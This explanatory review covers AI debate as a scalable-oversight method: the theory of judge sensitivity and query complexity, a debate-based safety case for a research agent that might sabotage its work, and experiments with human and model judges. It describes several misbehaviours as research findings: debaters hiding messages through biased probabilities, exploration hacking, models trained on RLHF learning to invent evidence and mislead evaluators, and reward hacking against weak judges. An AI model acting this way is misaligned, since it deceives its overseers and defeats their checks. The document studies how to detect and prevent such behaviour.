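To calculate sensitivity, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight, over all the sub-claims, that satisfies this condition. Bob then uses the weights that reach this minimum and picks one sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, Alice's false answers form one of these sets, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. Mathematicians call this sensitivity fractional block sensitivity, and it is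 the ρ in the definition of stability.

In the earlier example, a claim needs the support of most published papers. If Alice says that two thirds of them support it but there is really no majority, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. A paper picked at random from her two thirds is therefore misreported with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4, and the sensitivity is 4. With exactly 99 papers, at least 17 of her 66 reports of support must be false, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9.

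| Alice's argument, with 99 sub-claims | False answers needed to mislead | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority must hold, and she says 66 do | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| A majority must hold, and she says 50 do | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All must hold, and she says they do | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| One is enough, and she says all 99 hold | 99 | 1 | 100% |

When Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. With a limit of 4, she loses. She would lose even if the 50 papers were genuine, so a supervisor should treat her claim as "not shown" rather than "false". Someone defending the opposite claim, that there is no majority, would fail the same test.

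The saving grows when sub-claims have sub-claims of their own. Whether one paper is sound might depend on 99 further points, and each of those on another 99. After three rounds, the argument has 99³ = 970,299 final points. If the sensitivity is at most 4 in every round, a lying Alice loses a debate with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. An honest Alice never loses, so one defeat is enough to reject her argument. About 300 debates, each ending with a single human judgement, would expose a lie 99% of the time.

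Bob has to understand how the sub-claims fit together but not which ones are false, so Alice can't beat him by hiding the flaw. The guarantee also applies to every individual question, and following the rules honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice still has to know the correct answers to her sub-claims and find a way of dividing them that keeps the sensitivity low.

### Arguments in which every step matters

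The method saves no work on conjunctive arguments, in which all n parts must hold. Each part could overturn the conclusion by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is n. If an argument has forty parts in each of three rounds, the complete argument has 64,000 final points, and one debate has a 1 in 64,000 chance of catching a lie.

Adding a second, independent forty-step argument for the same conclusion leaves the sensitivity at 40. Matching each step of the first argument with a different step of the second gives forty separate pairs, and errors in both steps of any pair would break both arguments. A second argument does make honest work more likely to contain at least one sound proof, but the calculation has to allow for a liar who puts one error in each argument.

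Li and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable for questions that depend on imprecise human judgement, because an argument that fails if any one of many uncertain judgements is wrong deserves suspicion. The restriction works well for a summary of a scientific literature, but less well for legal contracts and computer programs, which debate would be useful for checking, because a single clause or line can change everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and using prover-estimator debate for the rest.

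Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better while it treats human judgement as a black box. Their proof covers a checker who can see the entire argument, has an honest Bob to help and can ask m questions about human judgement. If the sensitivity is at least ρ in each of d rounds, some other set of human answers would reverse the conclusion, and the checker would notice the difference with probability at most m/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, the checker must ask at least 58 questions to be right at least 95% of the time with either set of answers. For the argument with forty parts per round, the minimum is 57,600 questions.

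The lower bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge asks about only one step. The bound counts Bob's predictions of human judgement as well as the judge's questions, and Bob may have to check every step. Doubly-efficient debate saves human time on a conjunctive argument, but the debaters still have to work through all of it.

For problems with a precise mathematical definition, the PCP theorem, a result from the 1990s, shows that a proof can be rewritten so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a meaningful check of the whole. In effect, the rewriting spreads any flaw over many places. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the theorem fails when the steps depend on a black box. Rewriting a proof this way requires the exact rules for checking each step, and nobody can write down the rules of human judgement.

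People's answers to different questions have some structure, whereas the lower bound allows them to be completely unrelated. For example, someone who sees a flaw in one study will probably see the same flaw in a similar study. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress depends on relaxing the black-box assumption, or perhaps on using the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, found methods that need no opponent. They work if the result still holds when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. Many summaries of evidence might meet the first condition, but it is hard to see why human judgement would meet the second.

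### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work in bits, the ones and zeros that make up a debate transcript. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict.

Their main method resembles doubly-efficient debate. A circuit, which is a network of simple operations called gates, can represent any fixed yes-or-no calculation. Each gate usually combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates. Doubling the number of gates adds only one bit.

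Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a fixed multiple of log n bits, where n is the length of the input in bits. They also prove that the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits whenever the answer can depend on any part of the input, and that letting the judge choose bits at random barely helps.

The paper gives the example of an input of a million bits, for which the judge would need to read only about 20 bits. That is the minimum, because log₂ of a million is about 20 and the judge may need to read a multiple of that, depending on the problem. If checking the debate directly would take a circuit of n³ gates, for example, the judge would need to read about 63 bits.

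These numbers are remarkably small, but they don't measure how hard a hidden flaw is to find. Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which gate is wrong, and obfuscated arguments can't arise. Nearly all the bits the judge reads just specify where to look. The calculation is also fixed and known to everyone, whereas a real judge may have to decide whether a paragraph is misleading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave realistic debaters and human judgement as open problems.

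### When the judge is wrong

All these results depend on how reliably people answer the last question. In the example with 300 debates, an honest Alice should win every time. But if the people checking the last sub-claims make random mistakes 1% of the time, she has only a 5% chance of winning all 300. The supervisor could then no longer sensibly reject her after one loss, and would have to consider how often she loses, which might be 1% of debates if she is honest and about 2.5% if she is lying. Asking several people each question would help if their mistakes are independent.

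It wouldn't help if they all made the same mistake. A dishonest Alice chooses how to divide her claim, so she can try to put the falsehood in a sub-claim that people wrongly believe. Bob may then pick the right sub-claim and still lose. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether their guarantee could hold with an oracle that is wrong about a limited set of questions.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show how systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. Diversity matters because adding jurors who share a bias can make the verdict less accurate. If seven jurors err independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 71% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each juror's chance to 40%, the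 majority is right only 29% of the time.

The models on an AI jury may be far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of jurors from the same model family, where 1 means they always err together. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family and about 0.66 to 0.71 for another. At a correlation of 0.7, the average of seven votes is only about as reliable as the average of 1.3 independent votes. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent. In debates, juries have so far helped human judges more than model judges.

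The protocols also assume that the sub-claims, if true, settle the original claim. Li and colleagues require the agreed rule to reject any division that fails this condition, and they assume that people can easily verify whether it holds. But readers of a locally fluent argument often get this judgement wrong. In the cancer-screening example, "patients survive longer" is true if it refers to time since diagnosis. Checking sub-claims at random would reveal nothing false, because the fault is in treating that sentence as evidence that the programme saves lives.

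*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in prover-estimator debate. A debater could define a term differently in different sub-claims, and people who see only the final sub-claims might not notice. Cross-examination, in which Bob questions copies of Alice about what she meant, is designed to prevent this. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include it, and Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol will combine the two.

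Even a correct verdict doesn't rule out manipulation. Holland and colleagues consider a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which Alice also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can win honestly while choosing evidence that points towards maintenance. They study this mathematically using the version of doubly-efficient debate with probabilities. Alice shifts every probability slightly up or down, depending on a hidden message. A small enough shift has almost no effect on her chance of winning, but the message becomes clearer as the debate gets longer.

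When K is 1, the theorem covers only shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points, and it guarantees a substantial information leak only after millions of steps. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object to a consistent lean over many rounds as well as to a single bad estimate. Looking at 100 rounds together reveals a lean about ten times smaller than looking at one, but the judge has to do more work. This remedy addresses a steady numerical bias, and it isn't clear how it would apply to a debater who selects true facts about a bridge.

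### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one to find out what debate would have to achieve in practice. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then sends back a research paper.

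The case rests on four claims. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. Playing well means giving correct answers nearly all the time. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use. And the setting is safe enough that the few remaining errors can't together cause a disaster.

These protocols mainly support the claim that playing well means being correct. To defend that claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges assess them all. The company would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, that the process itself finds the truth, and that small differences between the two don't matter, an assumption called stability. The space for evidence of stability in their argument is blank, and nobody has measured how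 many of the questions a research agent faces have stable arguments.

Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. They think training would average out random errors but not systematic ones. A company could test judges on mathematical questions with known answers, though good results there might not carry over to other subjects. Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block kinds of claims that people are known to misjudge.

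The claim about training has a separate gap. An agent might avoid trying strategies that training would reward, so that it never learns them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and know of no reliable way to rule it out. They concluded in 2025 that their sketch was not yet enough to make a strong case for safety.

Before anyone uses the agent's research paper, a separately trained copy of the agent would debate questions such as whether the paper contains any untrue claims. The company would hold several debates and use the paper only if it passed them all. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a paper made up of true but subtly misleading claims might still pass. They propose also debating the agent's individual actions while it writes the paper, but say other methods may be needed to catch errors that look harmless individually and do damage together.

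## Debate experiments with human and model judges

The proofs about debate protocols assume ideal players. To see how real players do, researchers have run debates between people, and between language models prompted to argue but not trained to win. They usually measure how often the judge picks the right answer, and compare this with the judge's accuracy in consultancy, where a single AI argues unopposed.

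The judge can often question the consultant. Researchers usually assign the consultant an answer that is wrong half of the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates a system's output and nobody argues the other side. But a real system would usually give the answer it thinks best, so assigning wrong answers this often can make consultancy look worse than it is. Some experiments therefore use open consultancy, in which the consultant defends its own answer.

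### Whether the judge can see the evidence

Most of the early experiments used questions about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters had read the story and could quote from it, but the judge had not read it. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate for one or two turns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that neither version significantly improved judges' accuracy.

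Michael and colleagues (2023) hired half of New York University's debate team and got a better result. Their judges did significantly better after debates than after consultancy, a baseline the study introduced. Julian Michael describes the work in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Khan and colleagues (2024) then used language models as the debaters and again found an advantage for debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study reached up to 88% accuracy.

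Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges and added mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Debate had little or no advantage on these problems. Its advantage on the short stories also shrinks when the judge can see the text. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from debaters finding the right passage rather than judges weighing arguments. A judge looking for a shift in meaning or a missing premise already has the relevant text, so the experiments in which the judge could read everything are closer to that task.

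### Adding a critic to code and logic problems

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran a detailed experiment of this kind in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A model called the proposer writes a solution to a problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees, and both then make two rounds of speeches. A weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

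The problems were 976 programming tasks, which hidden tests mark automatically, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and produce the exact output for a new grid.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge that approves every solution. The measure combines the share of correct solutions that the judge approves with the share of its approvals that are right. It does the same for incorrect solutions and rejections, then averages the two. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

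| Debaters and judge | Problems | Change in macro-F1, in points | Wrong solutions accepted, as a share of all problems | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
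| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

The arrows point from consultancy to debate. Debate clearly helped three of the five pairings. The changes in the other two were not statistically significant, but the experiment could have missed gains of up to about three to five points.

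Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. False acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points as a share of all problems, including those the proposer solved, and judges rejected correct solutions no more often than before. Among wrong solutions alone, the share accepted by the larger Qwen judge was about 61% after consultancy and 33% after debate. For the Opus judge, it was about 70% after consultancy and 47% after debate. A training process that used these verdicts as rewards would still reward many wrong solutions.

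### What the critic and the judge have to do

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairings that improved, and neither held for the other two. Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more, or whether both simply reflect more capable models.

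A critic needs to be better at checking solutions than the judge is, not just better at checking them than at producing them. In every pairing, the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. But the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge, so neither judge had much to gain from its critic.

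To measure checking, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and label what each judge had done. A judge counted as checking if it did some work of its own, such as tracing the code, deriving the puzzle's rule or building a counterexample. The gpt-oss judge did this in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and in 16% when it saw just the critic's opening statement. It seems to have relied on the critic's claims instead of doing its own work. No person verified these labels, but labelling errors would have to differ greatly between conditions to produce a drop that large.

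One programming task shows how a critic can help. It asks for a tree with a given number of nodes, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of nodes, n, but the smallest total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then approved the program. When a critic pointed out the higher minimum, the judge worked out a three-node example that neither debater had tried. The smallest total for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program would accept 3.

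The gpt-oss judge did much worse with a program that printed 4 instead of 1 when n was 0. The critic named this case, although it misstated the program's output. The judge produced a neat table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for n = 0. The code contained no such rule, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

Even the successful judges may have relied on the critic more than these labels suggest. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares cases where the critic was right with cases where it was wrong. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The update concludes that the judges are probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view, even though the prompt told them to check for themselves.

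Some of that drop is unavoidable, because problems that fool the critic are usually harder. The finding is consistent with the high rates of checking, which cover only correct verdicts, and a judge can write out a check and still reach the critic's conclusion. But if judges mostly follow the critic, the method works only when the critic is honest and competent.

### How much the comparison matters

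Debate's gain over consultancy depends heavily on how well the judge does without a critic. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and construct their own tests. When the researchers removed those instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 and the debate score only from 0.833 to 0.847, so the gain fell from 14 points to 7.3. Using a judge as large as the debaters instead reduced the gain to 3.3 points. With both changes it was 1.9 points, which was no longer significant.

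The instructions to be sceptical may have encouraged the judge to invent faults. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected their answer because of a supposed indexing error that the line just above ruled out. However, removing the same instructions made the gpt-oss judge less accurate.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. On the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw the later speeches. In a preliminary test on the two Qwen pairings, adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference to the larger judge and made the smaller one worse.

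The June update adds mathematics problems. With a pairing that had failed on code, the gpt-oss judge was five percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Debate came out ahead because consultancy made the judge worse. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.750 when it read only the solution, 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after consultancy.

A commenter on the update objected that a critic free to agree with the proposer is a "scaffolded grader" rather than an opponent, and that scalable oversight needs to be tested under adversarial conditions. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial. Both sides can win, and the proposer defends an answer it chose. The bad solutions in these experiments were therefore honest mistakes, not designed to hide a flaw from the judge.

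The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it rewards judges who approve and reject in more equal numbers. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures, which show smaller but still significant gains of 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three original pairings that improved.

### Human judges who start with the wrong belief

In two recent experiments, people judged debaters who had been assigned opposite sides. In both, the researchers recorded the judges' beliefs beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already knew.

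In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a team led by María Victoria Carro chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each of 100 narrower subjects, they wrote one true and one false statement. For example, one true statement was that American policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the matching false statement was that the policy concerned exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, with three speeches of at most 100 words each.

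The team collected 507 human judgements across five versions of the experiment. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement. With a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

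These are changes within each group, and the two groups started at different accuracies, so after the sessions the debate judges were about nine points more accurate than the consultancy judges, rather than sixteen. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also fairly low when guessing gives 50%.

In another version, the team tested whether judges had learned something about the general topic. After a debate about aviation policy, the final question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges answered 58.4% of these questions correctly (95% confidence interval: 49% to 67%). This was nearly the same as their accuracy on the statements they had seen debated, but not significantly better than guessing.

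Rahman and colleagues studied claims about COVID-19, on which many people have strong opinions. They selected 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptical judges from 650 candidates. GPT-4o served as both debater and consultant. It could cite reference sources, and judges could question it. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. The ten-point difference in final accuracy was significant.

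Most of that difference came from judges with mainstream views, who were right 71.1% of the time after debates and 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptics scored 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Sceptics improved with both methods, so the result does not show that they need an opponent to change their minds.

Consultancy did the most harm when the consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right. The consultant talked the judge into the wrong answer in about half of these 140 sessions. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

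Judges had a better sense of how much to trust their own verdicts after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%. In Carro's experiment, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with about 61% for all judges.

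In both experiments, people who read both sides became more accurate, and people who heard only one side did not. This result is more convincing because the experiments used different debaters, topics and rules. But both tested short factual claims, which a judge can often decide by comparing the two sides' evidence. The experiments did not include long chains of reasoning, where a bad step is hardest to find.

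### Mixed results with model judges

Debate was less reliable when language models judged the same debates in Carro's experiment. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while three other proprietary models barely changed or improved slightly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

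The proprietary models could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left little room for improvement, so the team also instructed them to adopt either a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Claude Sonnet 4, it seemed to reinforce the judge's assigned belief. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges assigned the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those assigned the false one. These judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough, so their verdicts may reflect how they balanced the instructions rather than what persuaded them.

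Rahman and colleagues had better results with model judges. Debate beat consultancy for every type of model judge they tried, and by 19 points for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave both it and the debaters the demographic details and beliefs of their human participants.

The difference may be because Rahman's debaters had source material to cite. Carro's team suggests that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. They also suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not too much. The human results fit the second idea poorly, because human judges probably had the largest disadvantage and still improved.

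*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, using expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. The judges were two much weaker models that could rarely answer the questions alone. After debates, they were right 49.2% of the time on average, about the same as choosing between the two answers at random. They did better, at 57.0%, when they instead read arguments that the two models had written without seeing each other's.

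Jiang and colleagues propose that the two models cooperate instead. The models look for the point that causes their disagreement, and either one may adopt the other's answer. This raised accuracy to 62.1%, but the judge contributed almost nothing. In one analysis, GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, accepted the models' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have given 64.6%. The method also assumes that both models are honest, so it offers little protection against the failure that debate is supposed to prevent.

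### Votes, discussions and mixed panels

Carro's team also tested juries, using votes and discussions among both people and models.

Human judges were most accurate when the team combined the votes of those who had read the same debate. Majority votes went from 43.1% correct before the debates to 62.5% after, and votes weighted by confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of this improvement came from the debates. Individual judges in roughly the same data averaged about 61% after reading a debate, so voting added perhaps one to four points.

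Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four people, with a neutral coordinator, discussed each debate for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Among people who discussed debates with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

Discussion could make model judges less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When two of the three judges started with the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, so a single mistaken judge could sometimes persuade the other two. Enlarging the panels from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement with any method.

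Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels, whose seven judges came from five models and had different personas. In panels of seven identical models, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which made the difference. They also didn't test voting with mixed panels.

The identical judges tended to go along with the majority. In three-judge panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. In panels of seven identical judges, 16.5% of the minority judges who were right abandoned their answer, while 8.6% of those who were wrong switched to the correct one. The pattern reversed in mixed panels of seven, where the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

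Carro's team thinks this may challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but also suggests that judges told to hold a false belief may have held it more firmly. The jurors were discussing a verdict and had none of the roles or incentives of debaters.

### Debaters who don't believe what they argue

In these experiments, arguing for the wrong answer counts as lying, even if the debater believes that answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate lying from arguing for a wrong answer. They repeatedly asked four language models about moral dilemmas and contested questions, varying the wording, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

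All four models won more often when they argued for the position they had originally favoured. This seems to support the claim that lying is harder, but the judge may also have shared the debaters' opinions, which is likely for models with similar training. If so, a debater arguing sincerely would usually be defending the side the judge already preferred. The judge did choose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing.

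In a separate comparison that points the other way, Carro and colleagues showed another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater about the same question, one for the position the debater favoured and one against it. GPT-5-chat rated the insincere arguments, those against the debater's own position, as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. They were also more likely to attack the opponent's case. A judge who rewarded clarity and plentiful examples would therefore have favoured the side the debater didn't believe. The questions have no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether either kind of argument led judges away from the truth.

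When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six match-ups. The second speaker could respond to the other's latest speech and had the last word. In many other experiments, both debaters write at the same time and the researchers swap the order in which the judge sees their speeches.

### Right verdicts and broken arguments

All these experiments except the one on moral questions score judges on whether they choose the correct answer. A judge can therefore get a perfect score while accepting an argument that doesn't support its conclusion.

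Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give an example from a trial run with mathematics. The proposer had to find the largest possible value of a ratio, and asserted that a particular sequence produced it without properly proving it. The rest of the solution depended on that claim, but the critic accepted it and moved on to the arithmetic. The final answer was correct, so a judge who approved the solution would have been scored as correct. The researchers left such problems out of their original experiments for this reason, although their June update includes mathematics scored by the final answer.

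Scoring by the answer can also make the judge's task harder. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that a judge who finds a flaw in the reasoning may still have to solve the problem alone to know whether the answer is right, which is much harder than recognising one bad step. This removes some of debate's intended advantage.

A sound argument can also count as a failure if the answer key is wrong. Elasky's team had earlier tested debate on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found that it made judges far worse. With debate, judges accepted 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they read the solution alone. The researchers traced this to faulty tasks. One task's instructions were to count both the first and last dates, which makes ten days from 1 to 10 January, but the answer in its test was nine. A judge who followed the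 better argument was therefore marked wrong. The team later found problems in 57% of the tasks.

To test whether debate exposes arguments that fail only as a whole, researchers would have to plant such a flaw and see whether the judge finds it. No debate experiment published since 2025 appears to have done this. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) comes close, since its models debate to detect errors in another model's response. The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues inserted fallacies into some speeches, but it measured whether judges noticed a biased style, not whether they found the step that fails.

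A direct test could use pairs of arguments with the same correct conclusion, one sound and the other relying on a word that changes meaning partway through. Judges would say whether each argument is sound and, if not, where it goes wrong. Comparing judges who hear an opponent's objections with judges who don't would show whether debate helps them find the flaw. The sound arguments would show how often an opponent persuades judges that there is a flaw when there isn't.

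## What happens when debaters are trained to convince a judge

Most debate experiments use prompted models, which learn nothing from winning or losing. Training debaters to win makes a judge's mistakes more costly.

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, whatever the judge's reason for the score. Suppose a judge's only mistake is to accept any solution containing a certain phrase, and one wrong solution in a hundred contains it. In a test before training, the judge would reject 99% of wrong solutions. But wrong solutions are rewarded only when they contain the phrase, so it becomes more common with each update, and eventually the judge may accept nearly every wrong solution, even if nobody intended to exploit its mistake.

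### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that this can happen with human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward that imitates human ratings. The researchers trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They rewarded the second model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

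Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to evaluate each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to evaluate each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
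|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers barely became more correct. The question-answering model learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write arguments that were consistent but untrue or that contained subtle errors about causes. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models.

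The time limit probably made the evaluators easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. There was also no opposing debater to point out what the argument omitted.

### Training with an opponent

In August 2026, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent helps reduce reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes the experiment, in which each debate had three steps. In RLAIF, the reward comes from an AI model.

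1. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, reasoning privately and then writing a solution.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The judge runs eight times. If six verdicts favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both Alice and Bob and learned from both roles. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not trained. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it. For comparison, the researchers also did two other training runs, one with Alice and the judge but no Bob, and one that trained Alice on the true answers with no judge.

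They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 63 right solutions and 6 wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.69. If the judge later accepts 69 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, its approval rate rises from 69% to 93%, but its MCC falls to 0.33.

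Without Bob, the judge's MCC fell steadily while Alice's reward kept rising. Her accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With Bob, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and her accuracy peaked at 74.7% without a similar decline. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between that result and training without him.

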